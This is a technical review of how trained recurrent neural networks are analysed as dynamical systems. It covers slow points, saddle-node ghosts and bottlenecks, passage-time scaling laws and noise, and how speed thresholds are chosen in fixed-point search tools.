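# Slow points, bifurcation ghosts and bottlenecks in trained recurrent networks

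## Fixed points, slow points and ghosts: the basic ideas

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with feedback, in which the activity of the units at one moment helps determine their activity at the next. The feedback lets the network keep information after an input has ended, which suits it to tasks that unfold in time, such as remembering a cue or waiting through a delay. Neuroscientists train these networks on versions of the tasks they give to animals, then study the trained networks to form hypotheses about brain circuits. But training specifies only what the output should be and leaves open how the network produces it. Training a network of a thousand units yields a matrix of a million weights that performs the task, but no explanation of why it works.

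One way to explain how a trained network works is to treat it as a dynamical system, a rule that assigns a direction and speed of movement to every possible pattern of activity. The analyst then looks for places where the movement stops or nearly stops. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, gave a practical method for finding these places in trained networks, and later work has followed it. Places where movement stops completely are the classical objects of study, but trained networks do much of their computation where it only nearly stops.

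### The network as a dynamical system

The state of a network is the vector x of all its unit activities at one moment. With N units it is a single point in an N-dimensional space, and as time passes the point traces out a trajectory. The rate network that Sussillo and Barak analysed moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ

The term −xᵢ is a leak that would make each unit's activation decay to zero without other influences. The function φ, often the hyperbolic tangent, turns a unit's activation into a firing rate. The matrix J holds the recurrent weights, and B holds the weights on the inputs u. If we write the right-hand side as F(x), the equation becomes dx/dt = F(x).

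Other papers use variants of this equation. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) uses the firing rates as the state, writes the time constant τ explicitly, and adds a bias and noise inside the hyperbolic tangent. It also uses low-rank networks, whose recurrent weight matrix has few independent directions. A rank-two network of 100 units reduces to two latent variables, so one can plot its entire flow in two dimensions.

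Many networks instead update in discrete steps, h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)), where h is the state and u is the input. Each step moves the state by F(h, u) − h.

Speed is the length of the rate of change: |F(x)| in continuous time, |F(h) − h| in discrete time. The search for slow places works with half its square,

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which has the form of the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the discrete counterpart, q(h) = ½|F(h, u) − h|². Since q is one number that varies smoothly with the state, an ordinary optimizer can push it downhill from many starting states, and it reaches zero only at a fixed point, a state where the speed is exactly zero.

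A fixed point is defined for a particular constant input. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by its own constant input. They found a fixed point for each input, and those points did not exist without the input. An analyst who searches for fixed points with the wrong constant input is therefore analysing a different system.

The behavior near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F. For the rate network, its entries are −δᵢⱼ + Jᵢⱼ φ′(xⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small displacement gives the rate at which that displacement changes. In continuous time, displacements along an eigenvalue's direction shrink if its real part is negative and grow if it is positive. In discrete time, they shrink if the corresponding eigenvalue of the update rule has magnitude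 below one and grow if the magnitude is above one. An eigenvalue of 0 in the continuous-time convention corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in the discrete-time convention, which can easily cause confusion when comparing papers.

A fixed point that attracts along every direction is stable, and one that repels along every direction is a repeller. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a two-variable system, x₁′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂, where the prime denotes the rate of change. It has stable points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), and a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. States flow towards the saddle from two sides and then leave for one stable point or the other, so the flow near the saddle determines which one they reach. Simulating the system forwards finds stable points and simulating it backwards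 finds repellers, but neither will locate the saddle. Minimizing q can find all three types of fixed point.

### How two fixed points vanish and leave a ghost

Fixed points can appear and disappear as weights or inputs change. The simplest case has one variable and one parameter:

x′ = r + x²

The graph of x′ = r + x² against x is a parabola whose lowest point is at height r. When r is below 0, the parabola crosses the axis at two fixed points, a stable one at x = −√(−r) and an unstable one at x = +√(−r). As r increases, the two points approach each other, and at r = 0 they merge into a single fixed point that attracts trajectories from the left and repels them to the right. When r is above 0, the parabola lies entirely above the axis and there is no fixed point. This change is called a saddle-node bifurcation because, in higher dimensions, a saddle merges with a stable node.

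The state still moves slowly near x = 0 after the fixed points have disappeared. With r = 0.01, the speed is 0.01 at x = 0 and 1.01 at x = ±1, about a hundred times greater. A state that starts on the left moves quickly toward zero, slows down as it passes, and then speeds up again. The crossing time is roughly proportional to 1/√r, so it grows as r shrinks. In a real network, r stands for whatever combination of weights and constant input brings the two fixed points together.

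More dimensions change less than one might expect. As Kartofelev (2024), in *Lecture 7*, explains, the bifurcation plays out along one direction, and along the others the flow is simple attraction or repulsion. Sussillo and Barak's example is

x₁′ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

When a = −0.3, the system has a stable fixed point near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). When a = 0.3, both are gone, but q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where the speed is about 0.21. Trajectories from a wide area converge on a common path through this point and slow down as they pass it.

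A ghost is the slow region that remains just after a saddle-node bifurcation. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, describe it as a plateau in the landscape on which the state moves. Before the bifurcation, the state is like a marble that can rest in a small hollow on a hillside. If the hollow is filled in until it is a nearly level shelf, the marble no longer stops there but takes a long time to roll across.

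A bottleneck is any region that trajectories enter, cross slowly and leave. On a graph of the state against time, it appears as a long, almost flat stretch between two steep ones. A ghost that attracts from the sides makes a bottleneck, but so can other structures, such as a saddle, which slows trajectories that pass close to it before they move away.

A slow manifold is a line, ring or surface of states that attracts nearby states quickly and along which the state drifts slowly. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) starts from a two-unit network in which every point on the line segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 across it. Almost any small change to the weights destroys this continuum of fixed points and leaves either one stable point or two stable points with a saddle between them.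 The segment remains as a path that states still reach quickly and then drift along slowly towards a stable point.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Ságodi and colleagues call such a path a "ghost" of the continuous attractor, though it can contain real fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses "slow points" as another name for approximate fixed points, and *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) counts slow points among its fixed points. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use stricter definitions, in which a slow point must be a local minimum of speed and a ghost must also attract from every side. Koch and Nandan note that no formal definition of a ghost is generally accepted. The plain meaning, a remnant of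 a saddle-node bifurcation, is worth keeping because the 1/√r law for the crossing time depends on it. When a paper reports "fixed points", the first thing to check is how slow a point had to be to count as one.

### Why a finite task does not call for exact fixed points

If a network has to hold a value for a time T with an output error of at most ε, a drift of up to about ε/T in the direction that the output measures is harmless. Removing this drift entirely would bring no further benefit in training, because the training error is computed only over the trial.

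Kurtkaya and colleagues trained rank-two networks to withhold a response for a delay (75 milliseconds in one set of runs) and then give it for 50 milliseconds. Some networks solved the task with slow points, while others formed a limit cycle, a closed path that the state repeats indefinitely. The outputs matched during the trial and differed only afterwards. The networks with limit cycles then repeated the same sequence of activity, while those with slow points settled into steady activity, and the task favoured neither behaviour.

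The argument also applies to memory. Ságodi and colleagues point out that if behaviour lasts tens of seconds, a drift that takes 1,000 seconds or more has no practical effect. A true continuum of fixed points needs exactly tuned weights, which training by small noisy steps is unlikely to find.

Sussillo and Barak give four reasons for studying slow points as well as fixed points. The first is that tasks are finite, and another is noise. When random disturbances push the state around, a fixed point and a very slow point may be impossible to tell apart. The network can therefore use a slow point in place of a fixed one, and an observer who sees only noisy activity cannot tell which it has. Artificial networks have an advantage over brains here, because their equations can be examined without the noise to find out.

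Slow points can also indicate funnelling. In the two-variable example, the ghost gathers trajectories from a wide area into one path even though no fixed point exists, so a search for fixed points alone would find nothing and miss the main feature of the flow.

The remaining reason to look for slow points as well as fixed points is that neither trained nor biological networks are perfect. Sussillo and Barak tested their method on a 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it had to store two numbers. An ideal network would use a plane of fixed points, but the trained one had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two fixed points on it. Sussillo and Barak then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights. The speed rose all over the sheet and the output drifted, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place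 and the mean squared error stayed below 0.01. A search for exact fixed points alone would have found only a few isolated points, before or after the noise was added.

### When a linear approximation works at a slow point

Most of what one can say about a fixed point comes from linearization, which replaces F near the point by its Jacobian. Whether this is legitimate at a slow point is less obvious. For a displacement δ from a candidate point x*, the Taylor expansion is

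F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + F′(x*)δ + ½ δF″(x*)δ + …

where F′ is the Jacobian and F″ holds the second derivatives. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to exceed both of its neighbours:

|F′(x*)δ| > |F(x*)|
|F′(x*)δ| > |½ δF″(x*)δ|

At a fixed point the constant term is zero, so displacements can be arbitrarily small. At a slow point they must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the constant term, but small enough for the linear term to exceed the quadratic term. If the linear term grows as λ|δ| and the quadratic term as ½c|δ|², the permitted range is |F(x*)|/λ < |δ| < 2λ/c. This range is wider at slower points because |F(x*)| is smaller. Sussillo and Barak describe the permitted region as "annulus-like", meaning a ring around the slow point.

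Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* that linear approximations are valid locally around fixed points "but not around slow points". They also object that analysts choose their speed thresholds subjectively.

In the two-variable ghost, each side is partly right. At a = 0.3 its Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −2. (The published article mistakenly gives the second as −√2.) Across the path, in the direction (1, −1), both inequalities hold for displacements between about 0.11 and 4, a wide range. Along the path, in the direction (1, 1), the linear term is zero and the inequalities fail at every distance. The ring therefore has a gap in the direction the state is moving.

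This holds beyond the example. The gradient of q is the transposed Jacobian times F, and it must vanish at a local minimum of q. If F is not zero there, the Jacobian must have a zero eigenvalue. Dinc and colleagues use this to show that at such a point the motion along the direction of flow has a constant term and a quadratic term but no linear one, which is the form r + x² again. Linearization at a ghost describes how states enter the bottleneck but cannot give the time they take to pass through it.

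Linearization is better justified for slow points on a memory sheet. Sussillo and Barak tested it by replacing the averaging network with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the one for the nearest slow point. The approximation was good for storing a new pulse, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but fairly rough for moving the previous pulse into the older slot, where the mean squared error was 0.074, a typical error of about 0.27 on pulses of order one. They also report that the constant term was negligible in practice. That is plausible for a memory, where drift is a small defect. In a network that uses a bottleneck to time a delay, however, drift ends the delay, so dropping the constant term would remove the mechanism under study.

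This sets the order of work on a real network. The analyst first calculates how long a state should take to cross a region of a given speed, because that time determines whether the region matters for the task. The crossing time also gives a principled basis for the next step, choosing the speed threshold. The analyst then classifies each point that passes the threshold as a ghost, a saddle, part of a slow manifold or something else, and can safely attribute a function such as memory, timing or gating to it only after doing so. Training comes last, because the difficulty of teaching a network to form a bottleneck depends on how sharply the crossing time responds to small changes in the weights.

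## Calculating how long a state stays near a ghost

A state always gets past a ghost eventually, and for the one-variable equation x′ = r + x² with r above 0, the time it takes can be calculated exactly. The same calculation applies to a large network once the analyst has found the direction in which the state moves slowly forward and measured two numbers there.

### Solving the one-variable equation

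The speed at position x is r + x², so a short step dx takes a time dx/(r + x²). Adding up the steps from a starting point x₀ to an end point x₁ gives

T = ∫ dx/(r + x²) = (1/√r) [arctan(x₁/√r) − arctan(x₀/√r)]

The arctangent runs from −π/2 on the far left to π/2 on the far right. A state that comes from far on one side and leaves far on the other therefore has a passage time of

T = π/√r

A state that starts at x = 0, the slowest point, takes π/(2√r) to leave, half the time π/√r needed for the full passage. Its position is x(t) = √r tan(√r t), which hardly changes for most of that time and then rises rapidly. Papers quote both formulas, and which one applies depends on whether the input leaves the state upstream of the bottleneck or in the middle of it.

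The state spends half of the full passage time between −√r and √r, because arctan(±1) = ±π/4. However small r is, the state takes a time of about 1/L to come in from very far away to a distance L, and as long to leave, so the time from −L to L is roughly π/√r − 2/L. With r = 0.01, the full passage takes 31.4 time units and the part between −1 and 1 takes 29.4. *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019) uses the same arctangent formula for travel between finite points, which is the appropriate version when the ends of the bottleneck are close together.

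The solution also reaches infinity in a finite time, which no network's state does. Dinc and colleagues point out that terms of higher order than x² dominate once x is no longer small, and they may stop the state at a new fixed point. This has little effect on the estimate, because the delay ends when the output crosses some threshold, and moving that threshold hardly changes the time if it lies well outside ±√r.

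For a network that updates in discrete steps, the integral becomes a sum over updates. When r is small, each step inside the bottleneck is short compared with the bottleneck's width, so the sum is close to the integral and the state takes about π/√r updates to pass through.

### How general the square-root law is

An early use of this law came from solid-state physics. In some crystals the electrons form a periodic pattern, a charge-density wave, which impurities pin in place until the electric field exceeds a threshold. Just above the threshold, the wave starts to slide only after a delay, which ranged from about 0.1 to 1,000 microseconds in experiments. *Predicted power laws for delayed switching of charge-density waves* (Strogatz and Westervelt, 1989) analysed three models of this delay. In two of them, the pinned state merges with a saddle at the threshold, and the delay grows as ε^(−1/2),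 where ε is the fraction by which the field exceeds the threshold. Numerical integration matched this scaling close to the threshold, but further away the curve for one of the models flattened. The law describes the limit of small r, so fitting it to delays that are only slightly long will give the wrong exponent.

They noted that the law had already appeared in work on intermittent chaos and superconducting junctions. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, shows that it holds for any generic saddle-node bifurcation in a sufficiently smooth system of any dimension. "Generic" excludes degenerate cases, which Kuehn treats separately. For example, if the x² term were missing and the next nonzero term were x⁴, the integral would give π/(√2 r^(3/4)), and the delay would grow faster as r shrinks than in the generic case. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce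 such a case.

Physical measurements agree with the exponent. *Temperature bandgaps and engineered thermal state access in driven nanophotonic resonators* (2025) reports that the temperature of a tiny laser-heated resonator lingered before jumping to a hotter state, and that the delay followed the inverse square root of the laser's distance from the bifurcation. *Ghost State of Light* (2026) reports ghosts in an optical cavity that outlasted the cavity's photon lifetime by more than ten orders of magnitude. Their lifetime depended on both the distance to the bifurcation and the memory time of the oil in the cavity, whose optical response lags behind the light. In a network, π/√r is likewise in units of the slow variable's time constant, so the analyst has to convert it before comparing it with the length of a trial.

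### Reducing a large network to one variable

Dinc and colleagues derive the one-variable equation from the full dynamics. Let x* be a local minimum of speed where F(x*) is not zero, and let v = F(x*)/|F(x*)| be the unit vector along the flow there. Write z for a displacement from x* and κ = vᵀz for its component along v. Then κ changes at the rate

κ′ = vᵀF(x* + z) = vᵀF(x*) + vᵀJz + ½vᵀh[z, z] + …

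where J is the Jacobian at x* and h[z, z] collects the second derivatives of F in the direction z. The first term is just the speed at the slowest point, γ = |F(x*)|. The second is zero because JᵀF, the gradient of q, vanishes at a minimum. This removes the linear term for every z, so a small sideways displacement does not speed up or slow down the forward motion to first order either.

The third term still depends on the whole displacement. If all the other eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, sideways displacements decay quickly and what remains is proportional to κ, so z ≈ ṽκ. Here ṽ is the direction that J sends to zero, scaled so that vᵀṽ = 1. With β = ½vᵀh[ṽ, ṽ], the equation becomes

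κ′ = γ + βκ²

Setting k = βκ turns this into k′ = γβ + k². So r is γβ, and the full passage time is

T = π/√(γβ)

The vectors v and ṽ are the same when the Jacobian is symmetric, but trained networks seldom have symmetric weights, and using v in place of ṽ then gives the wrong β. T can also be calculated more directly from the curvature of q along ṽ, c = ṽᵀ(∇²q)ṽ. This curvature equals 2γβ, so T = π√(2/c). An optimizer that has found the minimum of q and can supply second derivatives already provides what is needed to calculate T this way.

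The derivation rests on several assumptions, and a real network can break any of them:

- The input is constant during the passage. If it changes, γ and β change with it.
- The sideways directions are all stable, and they relax much faster than the state crosses, so their decay rates must be well above √(γβ).
- β is not zero. A strictly curved minimum of q guarantees this, but a long flat valley does not.
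- Cubic terms are negligible. Inside the bottleneck κ is of order √(γ/β), so they are small if γ is.
- The trajectory goes through the bottleneck. A minimum of speed off to one side of the activity delays nothing.

The stability assumption fails for some of the ghosts that Koch and Nandan describe. If a ghost has an unstable direction, most trajectories leave along it before completing the passage. Koch and Nandan's model system for a ghost with two slow directions has a separate copy of x′ = r + x² for each direction, so it has two passage times.

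For a rank-one network the calculation needs no search in many dimensions. If the recurrent weight matrix is mnᵀ, with m and n two vectors of weights, Dinc and colleagues' rate equation reduces to

τκ′ = −κ + Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ + bᵢ)

where κ is now the network's single latent variable, τ is the time constant and b holds the biases. Let κ* be the point of lowest speed and write tᵢ = tanh(mᵢκ* + bᵢ). Then γ = −κ* + Σ nᵢtᵢ and β = −Σ nᵢmᵢ²tᵢ(1 − tᵢ²). Both come out negative if the state is moving towards smaller κ, and their product is still positive. The passage time is πτ/√(γβ). With their time constant of 10 milliseconds, a passage of 100 milliseconds needs γβ ≈ 0.1 and a passage of one second needs γβ ≈ 0.001.

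### A worked example in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak's two-variable ghost is small enough to check every step by hand:

x₁′ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

For any a above 0, the speed is lowest at (½, ½ + a/2). Both rates of change there are −a/2, so the speed is γ = a/√2 and q = a²/4.

The Jacobian there is symmetric, so ṽ = v. Its eigenvalues are 0 and −2, as found earlier, so the state moves slowly along v = −(1, 1)/√2 and relaxes at rate 2 perpendicular to v.

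The only second derivative that is not zero is that of x₁′ with respect to x₁, which is −2. This gives h[v, v] = (−1, 0) and β = 1/(2√2). Multiplying, γβ = a/4, and

T = π/√(a/4) = 2π/√a

The table lists this time for three values of a. The last column gives the arctangent formula's result for the stretch of the path from one unit before the slowest point to one unit after it.

| a | q at the slowest point | Lowest speed | Full passage time | Time from one unit before to one unit after |
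|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0225 | 0.21 | 11 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0071 | 63 | 57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000000025 | 0.000071 | 628 | 623 |

At a = 0.3, the value Sussillo and Barak plotted, the two times differ by almost a factor of two. The state moves only about 2.7 times faster one unit away from the slowest point than at it. The slow point is a ghost in the sense that it remains after a bifurcation destroyed the fixed points there, but it barely delays the state, and the π/√r law gives a rough estimate at best. By a = 0.01 the bottleneck accounts for nearly all of the time.

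Time also responds weakly to q. Between the first row and the last, q falls by a factor of nine million and the passage time grows about 55-fold. Since γ = √(2q), the general relation is

T = π / (β^(1/2) (2q)^(1/4))

For a given β, q must be ten thousand times smaller for the delay to be ten times longer. The delay also depends on β, so a state stays for different times near two ghosts with the same q but different β.

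### Saddles and slow manifolds follow different laws

A saddle also slows a passing state, but the arithmetic is different. Along the unstable direction a displacement grows exponentially at a rate λ, so a state that arrives with displacement δ in that direction leaves, at displacement L, after

T = (1/λ) ln(L/δ)

*Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) uses this formula to explain why systems linger at saddles. The delay grows only logarithmically as the displacement shrinks, so very long delays require extremely small displacements. With λ = 1 and L = 1, a displacement of 0.01 gives a delay of 4.6 time units, and 0.0001 gives 9.2. To match the 628 units in the last row of the table, the state would have to arrive within about 10⁻²⁷³ of the exact balancing line. Rounding error in an ordinary simulation is around 10⁻¹⁶, which normally limits the delay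 to about 37/λ.

A saddle can still cause a long delay if λ is small. In the third model that Strogatz and Westervelt studied, the pinned state turns into a saddle at the threshold instead of disappearing, and the saddle's unstable rate grows from zero in proportion to ε. The delay then scales roughly as 1/ε, with a logarithmic correction, and their simulations gave an exponent of −0.93. A measured exponent near −1 is therefore evidence against an ordinary ghost, if the data lie close enough to the threshold.

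On a slow manifold the state drifts at a nearly constant speed s, so it takes a time of about D/s to cover a distance D. Sussillo and Barak started their averaging network from points on its memory sheet with q of at most 10⁻⁷, which means speeds of at most 0.00045, and ran it for 1,000 seconds to make the drift visible. If their unit of time is one second and the speed stays at that limit, the state moves 0.013 in a normal 30-second trial and 0.45 in the 1,000-second run.

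| Cause of delay | Time | Effect of a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | π/√r | in r: 10 times longer |
| Saddle | (1/λ) ln(L/δ) | in δ: 4.6/λ longer |
| Slow manifold | D/s | in s: 100 times longer |

An experimenter can test for these differences by varying r or the point where the state enters. Changing a constant input or scaling a weight shifts r, and the delay at a ghost should scale as 1/√r. Moving the entry point should change the delay considerably at a saddle but very little at a ghost, as long as the state still enters upstream.

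### What noise does to the passage time

Suppose random disturbances push the state as it crosses:

x′ = r + x² + gξ(t)

where ξ is white noise of unit strength and g sets its size. Over a time T, white noise alone displaces the state by about g√T. The passage lasts about 1/√r, so the displacement is about g/r^(1/4). The bottleneck is about √r wide. Noise competes with the steady drift when these two lengths are similar, which happens at g ≈ r^(3/4).

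When r = 0, no drift is left at the center and only noise can carry the state through. It does so across a region of some width w, where the drift takes a time of about 1/w. Setting g/√w equal to w gives w ≈ g^(2/3), and hence a passage time proportional to g^(−2/3). Hathcock and Sethna (2019), in *Reaction rates and the noisy saddle-node bifurcation*, derived the mean exactly, for every value of r:

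T = g^(−2/3) 𝒯(α), with α = r/g^(4/3)
𝒯(α) = 2^(1/3) π² [Ai²(−2^(2/3)α) + Bi²(−2^(2/3)α)]

Ai and Bi are the Airy functions, which standard numerical libraries include. For weak noise the formula reduces to π/√r, and at r = 0 it gives about 6.27 g^(−2/3). Hathcock and Sethna's simulations agree closely with the formula. If r is negative, so that a stable fixed point still exists, noise pushes the state out after a time of about (π/√|r|) exp(8|r|^(3/2)/(3g²)). In a noisy network the mean dwell time does not change abruptly at the bifurcation.

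Noise makes the passage time vary from trial to trial before it changes the mean much. By the exact formula, the mean passage time at g = r^(3/4) is less than 3% below π/√r. When noise is weak, a disturbance at position x shifts the arrival time in proportion to g/(r + x²), and summing the variances along the path gives a standard deviation of about 1.09 g/r^(5/4). At g = r^(3/4), that is roughly a third of the mean. A network that uses a bottleneck as a clock would therefore become unreliable well before its average delay changed much.

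Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, compared a ghost with a saddle in simulations, with 30 repetitions at each noise level. The time spent near the saddle fell steadily as the noise increased. The time near the ghost, with r = 0.01, stayed constant over two orders of magnitude of noise strength and fell to half only at a strength of about 0.1, which is roughly consistent with the scaling estimate r^(3/4) of 0.03. The time near the saddle is more sensitive to noise because noise pushes the state off the balancing line, so the displacement δ in the logarithm cannot be much smaller than the noise.

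*Weak noise and non-hyperbolic unstable fixed points* (2013) proves the −2/3 power law at the bifurcation. As the noise weakens, the exit time multiplied by the noise strength to the power 2/3 settles to a fixed distribution. In one of the paper's examples, the state has a small chance of escaping backwards and never crossing, so the mean exit time is infinite even though typical times follow the law. The median is therefore a safer summary than the mean for data from a network.

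All of this assumes that the noise does not depend on the state. Hathcock and Sethna show that a change of variable can absorb smooth variation in noise strength. But *Semiclassical theory predicts stochastic ghosts scaling* (2023) reports a more complicated law for intrinsic noise, which arises when a population has a finite number of individuals. A spiking network may be closer to that case than a rate network with noise added to its units.

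To use the estimate in a network, the analyst has to rescale the noise along with the state. If every unit receives independent noise of strength σ, the component along v also has strength σ, and the substitution k = βκ makes g = βσ. In the two-variable example, the condition g ≈ r^(3/4) then simplifies to σ ≈ a^(3/4), which is about 0.4, 0.03 and 0.001 for the three rows of the first table. At σ = 0.001, the state still stays near the ghost with a = 0.0001 for about 610 time units on average, but individual passages vary by about 200. At a = 0, the state would never get through without noise, but with the same noise it takes about 1,250 time units on average.

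## Choosing the speed threshold that separates fixed points from slow points

A numerical search for fixed points almost never returns a speed of exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide how small a speed counts as zero. Published cut-offs for q differ by more than 27 orders of magnitude. The analyst can choose one using the formulas for passage time and drift, which convert any value of q into the time a state would stay near the point.

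### The search and its three settings

The analyst minimizes q starting from many states that the trained network visited during its task, keeping the weights and the input constant. Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states of a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were the stored memories and the rest were unstable. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) sought every fixed point of a random network, including those far from its activity. The search started from random states and continued until almost no new points appeared, which gave about 40,000 for one network of 100 units.

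The results of a fixed-point search depend on three easily confused settings. The stopping tolerance determines when the optimizer stops, and the acceptance threshold determines which of the resulting points the analyst keeps. The third is a set of rules for merging duplicates and discarding outliers.

Software can have a rule for stopping the optimizer but no rule for accepting the results as fixed points. Golub and Sussillo published the FixedPointFinder toolbox in 2018, and later packages contain classes of the same name. In one of these packages, rnntoolkit, the optimizer stops once every starting state has either reached a q below 10⁻¹² or practically stopped improving, and in any case after 5,000 iterations. The code then returns all the states, and no later step rejects those with a large q, so the "fixed points" from a run that hits the iteration limit can have any speed.

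The default learning rate in rnntoolkit is 0.0001. Its optimizer, Adam, changes each unit's activity by at most roughly the learning rate per iteration, so 5,000 iterations can move a unit by about 0.5. A search will not reach a fixed point if any unit starts further than that from its value there.

canns has the same stopping tolerances and iteration limit, but its default learning rate is 1 and it has a separate setting called final_q_threshold, with a default of 10⁻⁸. A user who keeps the defaults therefore aims for 10⁻¹² and accepts 10⁻⁸. BrainPy also treats the speed filter, the removal of duplicates and the removal of outliers as separate operations, and renn returns the squared speed of each point so that the user can filter afterwards.

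Both rnntoolkit and canns merge points that are less than 0.001 apart. This distance has to suit the acceptance threshold q. Near a fixed point whose slowest direction has eigenvalue λ, a state at distance d along that direction moves at a speed of about |λ|d, so it is accepted if d is below √(2q)/|λ|. With λ = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁸, states up to 0.014 away on either side are accepted, and one fixed point can appear in the results as more than twenty separate ones.

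A merging distance that is too large can combine distinct fixed points into one. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023), which fits dynamical models to neural activity, merged all candidates within a distance of 1. In Sussillo and Barak's two-variable system with a = −0.1, the stable point and the saddle are only 0.89 apart, so this rule would combine them, and the analyst would miss a pair that is about to collide and leave a ghost. Whether the rule combined distinct points in the fitted models depends on the scale of their state space.

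Distance filters can also discard useful points. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) tried keeping only fixed points within a distance of 1 of a state the network had visited. This suits a memory network, whose state comes to rest at the points that matter. But the fixed points of Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network were far from the oscillations and still predicted their frequencies. In the chaotic networks that Stubenrauch and colleagues studied, the fixed points lie closer to the origin than the activity does, yet a linear approximation at the nearest one predicts the direction of movement with a correlation of about 0.5. An optional function in renn removes any point with no other point nearby, so running it after merging duplicates can delete a genuine but isolated fixed point.

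### How Sussillo and Barak labelled their points

To find fixed points and ghosts, Sussillo and Barak ran the optimizer until it reported success or failure. When it succeeded, they called the point a fixed point if q was of the same order as the tolerance. If q was larger, they called it a ghost, because the optimizer had apparently settled in a local minimum above zero. This definition of "ghost" includes more than remnants of saddle-node bifurcations, since a local minimum of speed can have other causes.

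For slow points in general, they checked q at every iteration and stopped the optimizer as soon as q fell below a chosen cut-off. The resulting point need not be a minimum of q, and a longer run would have moved it further.

In the network that averages two pulses, the two best minima had a q of about 10⁻²¹, a million times the tolerance of 10⁻²⁷, so they counted as ghosts under the labelling rule. Sussillo and Barak acknowledged that they might be ghosts, and noted that q may curve so unevenly around a memory sheet that the optimizer has trouble converging. They called the points fixed anyway because the difference was too small to matter in practice. The passage-time formula supports this choice. With β = 1, a ghost with that q would delay a state for about 470,000 time units, and the longest gap between pulses in the task was 30 seconds.

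They used several looser cut-offs on the same network, from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, with 200 attempts at each level. They used 10⁻⁴ to draw the whole sheet. For the 2,000 points at which they linearized the network, they chose 10⁻¹⁰ as a compromise between making each linear approximation more accurate with a stricter cut-off and covering more of the sheet with a looser one. So even within a single network, the right threshold depended on how they wanted to use the points.

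### Thresholds in published work

Most later papers use a single threshold. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), which studies networks that classify what a sentence asks for, counts any critical point with q below 10⁻⁸ as a fixed point. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) accept values below 10⁻¹⁰ in networks that switch between rhythms, but define q without the factor of ½. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) infer network weights from neural activity and use two speed tolerances, 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from monkey motor cortex.

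The table converts these rules to q, which is half the squared speed. Speeds are per unit of time in continuous models and per step in discrete ones.

| Source | Rule as stated | As q | Speed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* | q below 7 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻³ | 0.12 |
| Sussillo and Barak, drawing the memory sheet | q at most 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 |
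| Sussillo and Barak, starting long test runs | q at most 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 |
| *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* | q below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸, if q includes the ½ | 0.00014 per step |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | squared step below 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 per step |
| Stubenrauch and colleagues | speed below 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.000001 |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues | tolerances of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁵ | the same, if they apply to q | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
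| Sussillo and Barak, three-bit memory and sine waves | optimizer tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Some of this variation is justified. Stubenrauch and colleagues compared the number of fixed points with a theoretical prediction, so they needed to exclude slow local minima, which would have inflated their count. The very loose cut-off at the top of the table did little harm, because the points it excluded had much larger q than the points it kept.

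*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) is one of two papers that avoid a fixed speed threshold. It looks for points where the speed is much smaller than the linear term of the Taylor expansion, whether or not they are minima of q. This applies Sussillo and Barak's first inequality as a test. An advantage of this test is that both sides scale in the same way when the units change. It suits the line of slow points that the sentiment networks use to add up sentiment, but it is less suitable for a ghost, which always fails it along the direction of travel.

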